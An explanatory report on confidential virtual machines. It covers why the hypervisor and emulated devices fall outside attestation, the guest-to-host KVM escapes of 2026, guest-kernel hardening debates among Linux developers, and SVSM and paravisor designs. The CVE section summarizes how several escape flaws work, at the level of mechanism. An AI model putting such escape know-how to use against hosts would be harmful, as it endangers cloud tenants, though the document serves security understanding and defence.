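# The hypervisor, host kernel and emulated devices as unmeasured attack surface for confidential virtual machines

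## What a launch measurement covers and why the host is left out

A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a virtual machine whose memory and registers the processor shields from the computer that runs it. Cloud customers use one when they want to process sensitive data on rented servers without relying on the provider's software or staff. The main hardware designs are AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA. In each, the hardware signs a statement that lets a remote party check what software the confidential VM held when it started. The statement does not cover the provider's own software, which creates the confidential VM and then supplies its disk, network, interrupts and clock.

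### Guest, host and the memory between them

A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer but shares a physical server with others. The software inside it (firmware, operating system kernel, applications) is the guest, and the software that runs it from outside is the host. The central part of the host is the hypervisor, which creates virtual machines, schedules them on the processor and interrupts them. On Linux servers this is usually KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A separate program, often QEMU, emulates the guest's disk, network card and other hardware. Some of that hardware is long obsolete, such as the virtual floppy drive affected by VENOM, the flaw covered in DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015).

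Guest code runs directly on the processor until something happens that the host must handle, such as a disk access or a timer interrupt. The processor then performs a VM exit, saving the guest's registers and switching to the hypervisor, which handles the event before the guest resumes. In ordinary virtualization, the hypervisor can read those saved registers and can read or change all of the guest's memory at any time.

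SEV-SNP takes that access away, and *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the mechanism in detail. An on-chip co-processor, the Platform Security Processor (PSP, which AMD now calls the AMD Secure Processor), generates a separate encryption key for each guest. The memory controller encrypts the guest's data with that key before writing it to the memory chips, and the processor encrypts the registers at every VM exit. The Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records who owns each physical page, is meant to stop the host from altering or swapping pages unnoticed, though attacks such as XCA's *Mior* (2026) target how the PSP sets up that table.

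A guest has to share some memory with the host to use the devices the host provides. Its memory is therefore divided into private pages, which the host cannot read, and shared pages, which both can read and write. One bit in the guest's own page tables marks each page as private or shared, and the host cannot override it. Disk and network data pass through a bounce buffer, a shared region that the guest copies data into and out of. The hardware does not protect shared pages, so the guest has to encrypt sensitive data before placing it there (commonly with TLS for network traffic and LUKS for disks) and check any data it reads back. Recent AMD processors let a physical device that has proved its identity write directly to private memory, but this does not help with devices that exist only in host software.

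Everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold makes up the trusted computing base. For SEV-SNP, Asad and colleagues count AMD's silicon, the PSP's firmware, AMD's handling of its keys, the cryptographic algorithms and the guest's own code. The hypervisor, the host kernel, the management tools, administrators with root access and the other customers on the server all fall outside. (AWS Nitro Enclaves draw the line elsewhere and keep the hypervisor inside.)

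### From the first page to the signed report

The host starts the confidential VM, and this is the reason for measuring anything. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, note that the host loads the guest's firmware, bootloader, kernel and kernel command line, and that all of these count as untrusted until attestation has established their integrity. On SEV-SNP the launch runs through three commands from AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025):

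1. SNP_LAUNCH_START. The hypervisor opens a new guest and gives the PSP a policy, which settles for example whether the host may use debugging commands on the guest. The policy stays fixed from then on, and every later report carries it.
2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE. The hypervisor submits the guest's initial memory page by page, and the PSP folds each page into a running hash.
3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The PSP closes the hash. If the guest's owner supplied a signed identity block with the expected value, the PSP compares the two and refuses to start the guest on a mismatch.

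The finished hash is the launch measurement. At each page the PSP computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page contents, guest address, page type, access permissions)

so that one changed byte, one page at a different address, or the same pages in a different order will give a different final value.

In a typical direct boot, where the host supplies the kernel together with the firmware, the measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial ramdisk, the kernel command line and the starting state of the processor. A few pages are not hashed. One holds keys that the PSP writes for the guest, and hashing them would change the measurement at every launch. Another lists the processor's features. The PSP checks that list at launch instead of hashing it, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, the check is useful only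 if the guest kernel relies on that page at every stage of boot. Under QEMU, the host also generates the ACPI tables, which describe the hardware to the guest kernel, and the firmware fetches them after the PSP has closed the launch measurement.

The launch measurement also excludes anything the guest loads or changes after launch, such as mounted disks and downloaded code. Owners can extend its coverage slightly by putting the root hash of a read-only filesystem on the kernel command line, which lets the measured kernel check every disk block against that hash.

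Once the guest is running, it asks the PSP for an attestation report over an encrypted channel that the host relays but cannot read. In the sequence described in AMD's slides on attestation, the owner compares the report with the expected values and only then sends the guest any secrets. To work out the expected values in advance, the owner must be able to rebuild every component byte for byte. Even a different timestamp inside a binary is enough to prevent a match.

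Intel TDX works similarly. The TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a protected processor mode, hashes the guest's initial memory pages into a register named MRTD. TDX also has four runtime measurement registers (RTMR0 to RTMR3), which the guest's software extends as it boots, typically with measurements of the firmware's configuration, the bootloader and the kernel. None of these registers holds a measurement of the hypervisor.

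### What the report contains

An SEV-SNP attestation report is about one kilobyte long. In its fifth version, which Asad and colleagues describe, it holds the following.

| Part of the report | Contents | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The launch measurement | The guest's initial memory and processor state |
| Identity and policy | Policy bits, image identifiers, guest security version, hashes of the owner's signing keys | The guest, as its owner set it up |
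| Report data | 64 bytes from the guest, such as a verifier's random number or the hash of a TLS key | Whatever the guest commits to |
| Host data | Bytes from the hypervisor | Whatever the host operator put there |
| Firmware versions | Versions of the PSP's firmware and the processor's microcode | AMD's own components |
| Platform information | Flags for simultaneous multithreading, ciphertext hiding, a boot-time check for memory aliasing, and direct device access | Processor and platform settings |
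| Mitigation vectors | Fixes active at launch and at the time of the report | Vulnerabilities in the platform |
| Chip identity | Chip identifier, processor family, model and stepping | The physical processor |
| Signature | An ECDSA P-384 signature | The whole report |

No row holds a hash, version number or name for the host kernel, QEMU or any emulated device. The host data field comes closest, since a provider could write its kernel's hash there. But the PSP signs those bytes as it receives them, so the signature would prove only that the hypervisor had supplied them. The platform flags describe the configuration of the chip and its firmware. If the same guest image ran on two identical servers, one with a patched KVM and one with a KVM that has a publicly known vulnerability, a verifier could not tell from the two reports which was which.

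### CVE-2026-99312 and the other escapes of 2026

How much leaving the host out of the measurement matters depends on how often hosts fail, and a good deal of evidence on that emerged in 2026. The most striking case is CVE-2026-99312, a KVM flaw that became public in November. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Oren Yomtov of the security firm Terra Security found the flaw, and that researchers used it to read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside their own virtual machine. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' virtual machines.

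The flaw concerns nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside itself. KVM confines each guest with a table that translates the guest's addresses into real memory. When a certain reset signal stopped an inner machine, KVM failed to restore the pointer to the outer machine's table and left it pointing to memory the kernel had already freed. An attacker who controlled the new contents of that memory could control the translation and reach any page on the server. The fix makes KVM rebuild this state on every such reset. A 2022 security patch for another nested-virtualization bug introduced the flaw, which stayed in the kernel for just under four years.

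To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed root access inside a guest on an AMD host with nested virtualization enabled. Intel hosts were not affected because the faulty code runs only on AMD processors. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had never enabled nested virtualization on AMD. Nobody has reported use of the flaw outside research.

Severity ratings for the vulnerability differ. The Linux kernel's CVE team gave it 8.8 out of 10, with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Red Hat gave it a preliminary rating of 5.6, "Moderate", and treated it only as a way to crash a server. DigitalOcean, which confirmed the exploit on its own hosts, called it critical. Red Hat's rating is hard to reconcile with the demonstration, because reading 127 GB of a host's memory is clearly a breach of confidentiality.

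Four earlier KVM flaws of the same year also centred on nested virtualization:

- In March, Alexander Bulekov and Fred Griffoul of Amazon reported a memory-corruption bug that had turned up through fuzzing, the automated feeding of unusual input. According to *KVM shadow EPT stale rmap use-after-free* (2026), it affected Intel and AMD hosts alike.
- In July came Januscape (CVE-2026-53359), a guest-to-host escape that Kim (2026), in *Januscape*, described as a threat to multi-tenant public clouds in particular. The bug had lain in the kernel since 2010.
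- In August the same researcher showed with Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561) that a guest could run commands on the host as root, as the security vendor Aviatrix summarizes it.
- In September a flaw on 64-bit Arm servers exposed host kernel memory to guests, the subject of The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026).

Researchers had been looking for bugs in nested virtualization for some time. Wilhelm (2021), of Google's Project Zero, looked for a virtual machine escape in KVM's AMD nesting code because AMD's growing share of the server market had made it a more interesting target. A provider can avoid most of these bugs by leaving nested virtualization off.

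It would not have avoided PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), a flaw in the Linux kernel's networking code, outside KVM, that surfaced in October. The kernel let a guest modify network packets after the host had checked them (Cimpanu, 2026, *PwnEscape vulnerability lets you escape KVM*). Each outgoing packet could carry back about 32 bytes of host memory, according to The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine, demonstrated this leak on the live sandboxes of the hosting company Vercel. Yibelo achieved code execution on the host only in the lab. The fix adds a check on the packets' checksum data at five places in the code. This time, Red Hat and the kernel's CVE team agreed on a rating of "Critical" (AlmaLinux, 2026, *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)*).

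Confidential VMs are designed to protect a guest from an attacker who has escaped from a neighbouring guest into the host. Such an attacker is in the same position as the malicious hypervisor in AMD's threat model. If the protected guest runs under SEV-SNP, a dump of the server's memory contains its private pages only as ciphertext, but contains its shared pages, including bounce buffers, exactly as the guest left them.

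### Reasons for leaving the host unmeasured

The simplest reason designers leave the host out of the trusted computing base is "its large SW attack surface", as Reshetova and Bilbao put it. This does not imply that anyone thinks the provider is malicious. A smaller trusted base has fewer places to fail. The escapes above support this reasoning, since the bugs were in memory management, nested virtualization and packet handling, parts of the host with little in common except that a guest could reach them.

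Host code also changes too fast for a list of approved hashes to keep up. The Januscape fix shipped in Linux 6.18.38 on 4 July 2026, according to Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026). By mid-November, when Elektronyk reported on CVE-2026-99312 in *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD*, the same series had reached 6.18.64, which is 26 further releases in about four and a half months, or about one every five days. To recognize hosts by hash, a verifier would need a reliable expected value for every kernel release a provider might run, as built by that provider, and for every version of QEMU. Fixes also reach operators unevenly. Debian's stable releases still lacked the CVE-2026-99312 patch on 21 November, according to KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312*. Depending on how strict the list was, it would shut customers out of newly patched servers or keep accepting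 vulnerable ones.

Even an accurate measurement of the host would go out of date once the running kernel changed. DigitalOcean closed CVE-2026-99312 with a live patch, which alters a kernel while it runs, so a hash taken at boot would still have described the vulnerable code. Attackers can also alter the kernel after it has been measured. In a second test, on a server that the researchers owned, a guest wrote 32 bytes of their choosing into a live page of the host kernel, and a monitoring module confirmed the change. A measurement taken at boot would not have reflected it.

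The last reason for leaving the host out is that SEV-SNP is designed not to trust it. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) describes the hypervisor under SEV-SNP as "fully untrusted", and Asad and colleagues call this a worst-case specification. If isolation holds whatever the host runs, then knowing what the host runs adds nothing to the secrecy of private memory. This argument is sound for private memory but weaker for data the guest receives through shared pages, where the host's behaviour still matters and a customer might want to know whether the provider had patched it. AMD's own wording is consistent with this limit, since Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* presents the technology as protecting a VM from a malicious hypervisor "in specific ways". Reshetova and Bilbao's threat matrix lists malformed and malicious input from the host among the attacks a guest kernel has to withstand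 by itself.

### What the designs exclude outright

Denial of service is out of scope in every confidential VM threat model. The host controls processor time, memory and bandwidth, and it can starve a guest of these resources, stop it, or withhold its attestation report. AMD describes this in its slides as trusting the cloud provider for availability. Customers who need a service to stay up have to rely on contracts and spare capacity elsewhere.

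The owner is also responsible for bugs in the guest's own software. A buffer overflow in a confidential VM's kernel is as exploitable as one in any other kernel, and a backdoored image still produces a valid measurement. Asad and colleagues also exclude most side channels, through which the host infers information about the guest from timing or memory access patterns, although AMD has closed some of them in newer processors.

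The remaining exclusion is invasive physical attacks, such as placing a device between the processor and its memory. The company that operates the hypervisor usually owns the building too, so the design is meant to protect guests from that company as an operator but relies on it not to open the machine. When researchers reported a way for a privileged attacker with access to the motherboard to compromise SEV-SNP guests, AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announced no mitigation, because the attack fell outside the published threat model. But after an earlier aliasing attack, BadRAM, AMD did add a boot-time memory check, whose result now appears among the platform flags of the attestation report.

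## The case for hardening the guest, and the kernel developers who doubt it

If the host stays out of the measurement, the guest has to withstand whatever the host sends it. Intel engineers have done much of this work for Linux, and they want the guest kernel to treat every value from the host as potentially hostile. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* starts from the fact that the hardware does not check most of what the host returns through shared memory or in response to the guest's requests (hypercalls). Several long-standing Linux developers objected to the plan in 2023, and in July 2026 maintainers were still arguing about which checks a driver needs.

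### Iago attacks

The underlying problem predates today's confidential VMs. Stephen Checkoway and Hovav Shacham described it in *Iago Attacks* (2013), named after the character who ruins Othello by lying to him. They studied systems that protect a single program from the operating system kernel underneath it. Such a program can keep its memory secret from the kernel, but it still has to make system calls to open files or obtain memory, and use the results the kernel returns.

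Checkoway and Shacham showed that a malicious kernel could take control of the program through return values alone. When the program asked for more memory, for example, the kernel could return an address inside the program's own stack, which holds the record of what to run next. Writing to this "new" memory would overwrite that record. The remedy is to check each return value before relying on it, in this case by making sure the new region does not overlap memory already in use.

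A confidential VM has the same problem one level down, where the guest kernel takes the place of the program and the host takes the place of the kernel. Sometimes the parallel is exact. Kleen and Reshetova describe an audit of Linux's code for PCI, the standard bus through which a computer finds its devices. The auditors made sure that the address ranges the kernel sets aside for devices, based on what the host reports, do not overlap each other or the guest's memory.

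### Malformed and malicious input

Reshetova and Bilbao wrote the Linux kernel's document on this threat model. They describe the host as a more powerful external attacker, because it is on the same machine and controls most of the guest kernel's communication with hardware. Their two objectives are to keep the guest's private memory and registers confidential and intact, and to stop the host from gaining privileges inside the guest kernel. Their matrix lists four threats but no countermeasures, so the last column below draws mainly on Kleen and Reshetova.

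| Threat | What the host does | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious configuration | Changes the guest's firmware, bootloader, kernel, modules or command line | Measurement and attestation |
| Attacks on data | Reads, alters or replays data passing between the guest and its devices | Encryption and authentication inside the guest, with separate protection against replay |
| Malformed runtime input | Sends a value that guest code cannot handle correctly | Removing or fixing that code |
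| Malicious runtime input | Sends a valid value chosen to do harm | Ignoring the value, or getting it from a source outside the host's control |

The two kinds of runtime input need different defences. Malformed input breaks an assumption in the code that reads it. For example, a device might report a message longer than the driver's buffer, and a driver that does not check the length will write past the end. That can give the host control of the guest kernel. Adding one check fixes this bug, and fuzzing is good at finding such bugs because they often crash the guest.

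Malicious input passes every such check. Reshetova and Bilbao give the examples of a false time and bad data for the random number generator, and add that the timing of an event can itself be an attack. A more recent example is *virtio_balloon* (Tsirkin 2026), a patch for the device through which a guest returns unused memory to the host. A planned optimization would let the host report that it had already zeroed those pages, so the guest could skip zeroing them. A bounds check could not catch a false report, because "already zeroed" is a valid answer whether or not it is true. Somebody had to consider what the guest would do if it believed the host. Michael Tsirkin, who maintains virtio in Linux, made confidential guests ignore the report and clear the pages themselves.

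### Intel's mitigations

Kleen and Reshetova found that device drivers account for more than 95% of the guest kernel's use of host-controlled interfaces. Linux includes drivers for many kinds of hardware, but a cloud guest needs only a handful, so their main defense is a device filter with a list of permitted drivers. When Linux detects a device, it normally calls the matching driver's probe function, which sets the device up. The filter blocks that call for any driver not on the list. Intel's list covers five virtio devices: disk, network card, console, shared folders (9p) and socket connections between guest and host (vsock).

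The filter has a gap, because drivers also have initialization functions that run whether or not a matching device exists. In Linux 5.15, Kleen and Reshetova counted 198 of these functions, with 5,198 places in the code that could take in a value from the host. They respond with a restriction on each channel:

- Device registers that appear as memory addresses (MMIO) stay private by default. The kernel shares them with the host only for a permitted driver.
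- PCI configuration space, where a device describes itself, is off limits for devices without a permitted driver. The kernel marks those devices as failed, which blocks all reads.
- I/O ports, an older way to reach devices, work only for a few short ranges. The serial port works only in debug mode.
- CPUID, the instruction that reports processor features, can fetch values from the host only in one range reserved for software. Other requests that would have gone to the host return zero.
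- ACPI tables have an allow-list of six, out of more than 55 kinds.

The guest also switches off features it doesn't need, such as the kernel's handling of hardware error reports. Virtio has several variants, and Intel hardened only one way of connecting the devices and one layout for the queues that carry their data. It also moved virtio's list of free buffer entries out of shared memory, so the host can no longer edit the list while the driver is using it. Audits and fuzzing then cover the remaining code.

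When the kernel detects corruption, Kleen and Reshetova want it to panic (stop running). Their threat model already lets the host shut the guest down, so a panic gives the host no new power. But a panicking kernel stops its other processors by sending them signals, which the host can withhold. A fully reliable stop remained future work.

One option on the kernel command line turns off the device filter and many of the other restrictions, so Kleen and Reshetova tell verifiers always to check for it during attestation. A verifier can then learn from the guest's measurements whether the guest started with its defences on, even without knowing anything about the host.

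### Threats outside the specification

The specification covers the kernel but not the programs that run on it. Some debugging and test tools read device registers directly. If the owner runs one inside the guest, the host controls the values it reads and can exploit a flaw in how the tool parses them. The kernel blocks several of these routes for ordinary programs, but a privileged program can still read I/O ports through the special file /dev/port.

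Kleen and Reshetova also exclude the kernel's printing and debugging routines when they take parameters from the host. They assume that the hypervisor is KVM with QEMU, so their analysis may not hold for an owner whose provider runs something else.

ACPI tables leave a different kind of gap. They can contain small programs, which the guest kernel runs in an interpreter. Under TDX the guest's firmware measures the tables, so a verifier can see that one has changed, but can't reasonably be expected to know which harmless-looking table will trigger an unknown bug in the interpreter. The allow-list still admits the largest table, the DSDT, and Intel had not yet hardened the code that processes it. The specification describes the first version of TDX, and later kernels may have closed some of these gaps.

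### The dispute of January 2023

In *Linux guest kernel threat model for Confidential Computing* (25 January 2023), Reshetova asked Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable Linux releases, how best to get Intel's threat model reviewed. Kroah-Hartman called it "a very funny threat model" and asked how realistic it was, given all the other ways a hypervisor can interfere with a guest. He added that SEV and TDX "really do not work". David Alan Gilbert of Red Hat agreed about the original SEV but had seen no good argument against SEV-SNP or TDX.

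The more lasting objection concerned the drivers. Kroah-Hartman accepted that Linux's PCI drivers could not cope with hostile devices, and said this was "never anything that Linux was designed for". According to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2023), a driver gained nothing by distrusting the devices of a hypervisor that already had full access to the guest. Confidential VMs removed that access, which gave drivers a reason to distrust devices, but the drivers did not change.

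Kroah-Hartman proposed that devices prove their identity through hardware attestation, as processors do, or that Intel and its allies design a new bus for this purpose. Gilbert replied that attestation for PCI devices was not ready and would not necessarily help with virtual devices, since the hypervisor implements those in software. Gilbert wanted to secure only the few drivers that a confidential guest needs. Kroah-Hartman answered that every user wants a different subset, so all the drivers would eventually need to be secured.

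Other developers questioned whether the problems Intel was fixing were bugs at all. One Intel patch addressed a crash that occurred when the kernel read the same PCI configuration value twice and got different results. In Reshetova's thread, Leon Romanovsky complained that a new threat model let Intel "invent" bugs, and argued that a device that behaves this way should be replaced or blocked. Theodore Ts'o, a veteran kernel developer, said that specifications exist so that software can rely on hardware, and that nobody double-checks whether the processor adds two and two correctly. Storing every configuration value to avoid a second read would also use memory. Ts'o had warned earlier that maintainers might merge hundreds of patches and then find they were only 5% of what was needed.

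Ts'o's comparison holds for physical hardware, where a device that gives two different answers is faulty and rare, but not for a confidential VM. There, the processor that does the addition is inside the trusted computing base and the emulated device is outside it, so the host can change the device's answer between two reads at any time. Blocking bad devices does not help because, as Gilbert noted, a device can claim any identity. The objection about the burden of the patch is harder to dismiss. Reshetova first defended the patch as useful on ordinary machines, but conceded after Ts'o's reply that this argument was weak. Even for confidential guests, she ranked the double read below bugs that corrupt memory.

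Daniel Berrangé of Red Hat and James Bottomley took positions in between. Berrangé suggested that a guest should not trust the host with secrets but would generally still expect it to implement devices faithfully. He saw protection against malicious devices as an interesting additional task. Bottomley argued that most cloud providers were aiming for limited trust, where the guest need not defeat every attack as long as it can detect interference. He later argued that crashes are harmless if they reveal nothing and that a device reading outside the shared buffers gets only ciphertext, so the remaining problem was a device that tricks the guest into giving up secrets by returning unexpected data. He expected some defences against this to take less work than verifying everything a device does. However, detection is a weak defence against malicious input, because the guest cannot tell that a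 valid value is false.

Rödel (2023), replying in the same thread, explained why developers would harden drivers. Once the guest stops trusting the hypervisor, the interface between them becomes an attack surface, which developers can either shrink or harden. Rödel preferred to shrink it wherever possible, by moving the hypervisor's functions into the guest or the hardware until the guest relies on the hypervisor only for processor time. Interrupt handling was already moving out of the hypervisor. Device emulation is harder to move, because the hardware offers little support for it and performance would suffer. He therefore expected it to stay in the hypervisor for the foreseeable future, except for devices that hold secrets, such as a virtual TPM (a security chip that stores keys). Hardening was the only option left for the other devices' drivers.

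The thread led Bilbao, then at AMD, to post the first version of the kernel document that March, after Ts'o had asked for an agreed statement of what was in scope. Its authors later narrowed it to SEV-SNP and TDX, according to the version history (Bilbao, in *docs*). Tsirkin (2023) wrote that he had already applied patches adding validation to virtio and intended to continue. Intel's list of permitted drivers was less successful. By Tsirkin's later account, developers tried to mark which drivers were suitable for confidential guests, but the kernel community rejected this on the grounds that hostile devices are no different from buggy ones and that all drivers should be fixed. Whoever builds the guest therefore has to choose its drivers.

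### Host-to-guest bugs in 2026

Automated bug-finding reopened the question in 2026. Security reports to the kernel had increased, though most described ordinary bugs. In response, Willy Tarreau added a general threat model to the kernel's documentation on 9 May (*History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst*, 2026). *The Linux Kernel threat model* states that the kernel assumes hardware follows its specification. If a device breaks that specification, any resulting misbehaviour is a regular bug, not a vulnerability, unless the driver's documentation describes the driver as hardened against hostile input. One example is a device that reports values outside their documented range.

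That is almost exactly what Reshetova and Bilbao call malformed input, which they list as a way to take over the guest kernel. The exception for hardened drivers could reconcile the two documents, but only for drivers documented as such. Tarreau's first draft, in *Documentation* (2026), made such an exception only for filesystems.

Whether a bug is labelled a security bug affects how its fix reaches users. Tarreau wants developers to report these bugs through the usual public channels, not to the kernel's security team. In an exchange with Demi Marie Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, he argued that regular bugs tend to get fixed faster. Obenour wanted a clearer path for groups that do care about hostile devices. An owner who watches only for security announcements could still miss a fix that matters to a confidential VM.

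The argument returned to virtio in July, when Mishal, in *virtio*, proposed four patches, three of which checked values that devices report. The first concerned virtio-mem, which lets the host change how much memory a guest has. Kroah-Hartman (2026), in *virtio-mem*, no longer disputed that a guest might distrust its host. He wanted the virtio maintainers to choose and document a threat model, because language models were producing a stream of reports and patches, and he was getting contradictory answers about which to accept. He suggested the approach used for USB, where the kernel distrusts a device until the driver's probe function has succeeded, after which further checks are optional. David Hildenbrand asked why a hypervisor that attacked the guest before that point would stop afterwards. He thought scattered checks added no security. He was willing to see virtio-mem made safe for confidential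 guests, but wanted the job "done properly or not at all".

Tsirkin wrote in *virtio-mem* (2026) that the threat model covers anything that can lead to information disclosure but excludes denial of service. A wrong block size in virtio-mem leaks nothing, so he had no objection to checking for one but said the check had nothing to do with confidential computing. Bilbao (2026) argued that language models can now find and fix the bugs, which answers critics who used to call device hardening a losing battle because a device could misreport too many values. He also thought that many small checks add up. Tsirkin disagreed, and warned that scattered changes for harmless problems can easily introduce new security bugs.

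Tsirkin's rule fits the two objectives in the kernel document, but it is hard to apply. The same missing check may cause only a crash in one driver and a memory overwrite in another, so a reviewer has to trace the consequences in each case. Mishal's series contained both kinds of bug, since the fourth patch fixed a use-after-free in the console driver, a type of memory error that attackers can often exploit. Contributors struggle with the distinction too. When Tsirkin questioned a patch for the network driver, Bommarito (2026) replied in *virtio_net* that the confidential computing threat model always confused him.

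### What guest hardening depends on

The case for hardening is strongest if a guest can run on a few drivers and those drivers can be made to withstand a hostile device. Five virtio drivers are few enough to audit. But each physical device passed through to the guest adds another driver, often one whose developers never considered hostile input. Kroah-Hartman's remark about subsets would then start to come true, and Intel's count of 5,198 places in initialization code suggests how fast the work could grow.

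The guest also needs the correct time, unpredictable random numbers and some assurance that its disk is the latest copy. No check can verify these if they come from the host, so even perfectly written drivers will not help a guest that lacks an independent source for one of them.

Upkeep is the hardest part to judge. Bilbao may be right that language models have made searching for bugs affordable, but attackers have the same tools, as the PwnEscape work showed by using GPT-5.6 Sol. Defenders can fix a driver once for everyone, but each owner then has to rebuild the guest image and update the expected measurement. Maintainers must also review every patch, and Tsirkin told Kroah-Hartman that limited manpower was the main reason nobody planned to validate filesystem code in the short term. If review cannot keep pace, Rödel's first option of reducing the guest kernel's contact with the host,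 for instance by placing a small trusted program between them, becomes more attractive.

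## The case for a trusted layer between guest and host

Supporters of a second approach want to put a smaller layer of software between the guest kernel and the host. At FOSDEM 2026, Rödel, now at AMD, said that hardening device drivers is difficult and always a best effort. He suggested that a small program inside the confidential VM could handle the host's devices and shield the kernel from malicious input. His proposal includes disks and network cards, though in Reshetova's 2023 thread he had expected these to stay with the hypervisor for the foreseeable future.

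Such a program needs protection from the guest kernel as well as from the host, because an attacker may already have broken into the kernel. The launch measurement must also include the program, so that a verifier can confirm it is there.

### Privilege levels inside the guest

SEV-SNP provides this protection by dividing a confidential VM into four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), numbered 0 to 3, with VMPL0 the most privileged. Asad and colleagues explain that these levels are independent of the usual split between kernel and applications, so an ordinary kernel can run at VMPL2. For every page of guest memory, the RMP holds read, write and execute permissions for each level, and the processor checks them at each access. Only VMPL0 can initially access a newly accepted page. Software at one level can grant less privileged levels only the permissions it has itself.

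Only software running at VMPL0 can accept a new page of memory from the host or create the register save area for an additional virtual processor. If a small program called a Secure VM Service Module (SVSM) occupies VMPL0, the guest kernel has to request both operations from it. The PSP measures the SVSM at launch along with the rest of the initial image.

Accepting memory is a good example of a job worth moving to an SVSM. The guest must never accept the same address twice, because a second acceptance would let the host switch the page behind that address at will. A kernel that tracks accepted memory itself has to inherit a record that starts with the first firmware code and pass it on whenever it restarts into a new kernel. An SVSM could keep one record for the VM's whole life, though Rödel presented this as a possible service, not an existing one.

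On AMD processors, the hypervisor switches between the privilege levels, so it could return to the guest kernel without running the SVSM. To detect this, the kernel sets a "pending" flag with each request, and the SVSM clears it after completing the request. If the flag is still set when the kernel resumes, the kernel must retry the request.

### From virtual TPM to paravisor

The best-known SVSM is COCONUT-SVSM, an open-source program written in Rust. SUSE published it in March 2023. It has since joined the Confidential Computing Consortium, which lists AMD, Microsoft, IBM, Intel, Red Hat and Google among the project's contributors.

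Its most developed service is a virtual TPM. Cloud software typically simulates a TPM's permanent storage with a file on the host. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025) reports that this file is often encrypted, but that encryption alone does not stop the host from tampering with it or restoring an old copy. COCONUT-SVSM instead runs the TPM at VMPL0. It generates a new identity key for the TPM at every boot and puts the key's hash in an attestation report that only VMPL0 can request, so a verifier can trace the TPM back to the hardware. At the time of Rödel's talk, this TPM could not keep its state between boots.

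A paravisor does more of the guest's work. COCONUT-SVSM's *Development Plan* includes a paravisor mode for operating systems with little or no support for confidential VMs. Microsoft built the OpenHCL paravisor for the same purpose. Oo's *OpenHCL* gives two reasons for choosing a paravisor over an SVSM. A paravisor can run Windows and older versions of Linux, and it can translate between kinds of device.

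Microsoft's hypervisor, Hyper-V, can run confidential guests with or without a paravisor. The Linux kernel documentation's *Confidential Computing VMs* describes how the work shifts.

| Task | Without a paravisor | With a paravisor |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up private memory at boot | Guest kernel | Paravisor |
| Handling instructions that need the host's help | Guest kernel's exception handlers | Paravisor |
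| Filtering interrupts from the host | Guest kernel, with processor features | Paravisor, which delivers only those the x86 rules allow |
| Emulating the TPM and the interrupt controller | Host, through shared memory | Paravisor, in private memory |
| Receiving the guest's hypercalls | Hypervisor | Paravisor first, with a few exceptions |

The guest kernel has no standard way to detect which of these services a paravisor offers, so Linux hard-codes Hyper-V's arrangement. A different paravisor would need its own changes to the guest.

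### A disk read through OpenHCL

Disk and network access is harder to move, because the paravisor has no disk of its own. On Hyper-V, guest drivers exchange messages with virtual devices over a channel called VMBus. Normally the software at the other end runs on the host, so the messages travel through shared memory. A newer version, Confidential VMBus, puts that software inside the paravisor. A disk read then works as follows:

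1. The guest's disk driver writes a request into a ring buffer in private memory and signals the paravisor. The host can neither read nor change the request.
2. OpenHCL translates the request for the device behind it. The guest might see a virtual SCSI disk, for example, where the real device is an NVMe drive.
3. OpenHCL passes the request on and handles the response. If the host sends a malformed reply, it reaches the paravisor's code before it can reach the guest's driver.
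4. OpenHCL reports the result over the private channel and raises an interrupt in the guest.

The trusted layer protects the contents of the disk block less than it protects the messages. As of Linux 6.19, none of OpenHCL's virtual devices could place bulk data in private memory, so the block still passed through unencrypted pages. For such cases, the documentation describes a bounce buffer that the host's management partition normally cannot see, which makes theft much harder but "not impossible". The hypervisor controls what that partition can see, so a compromised hypervisor could expose the pages. The owner therefore still needs disk encryption inside the guest.

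Rödel outlined a similar proxy for COCONUT-SVSM. The host would supply a simple virtio disk, and the SVSM could present it to the guest as an NVMe drive, or just check the host's replies before passing them on. SEV-SNP has the hardware features this needs, since VMPL0 can intercept the guest's device accesses and inject interrupts into the guest, but nobody had built the proxy yet.

### Intel and Arm

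Intel's counterpart to VMPLs is TD partitioning, which Kodalapura lists among the features of TDX 1.5. The paravisor runs as the outer confidential VM, and the guest's operating system runs as a nested VM inside it. Arm CCA has a similar feature called planes.

On Intel and Arm, the switch between layers happens within the confidential VM, without the hypervisor. Guest operating system events that need handling also go to the paravisor automatically, whereas on AMD this is a separate feature. Rödel concluded that an SVSM that only answers calls from the guest kernel has little use on Intel and Arm, and that they need a full paravisor. COCONUT-SVSM already contains code for TDX.

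### Availability in 2026

Microsoft is ahead in deployment. When it released OpenHCL's source code, it reported that more than 1.5 million Azure VMs had run with OpenHCL in the previous month. This is mostly evidence that OpenHCL was mature as ordinary VM software, since Microsoft was still planning to bring it to its confidential VM types.

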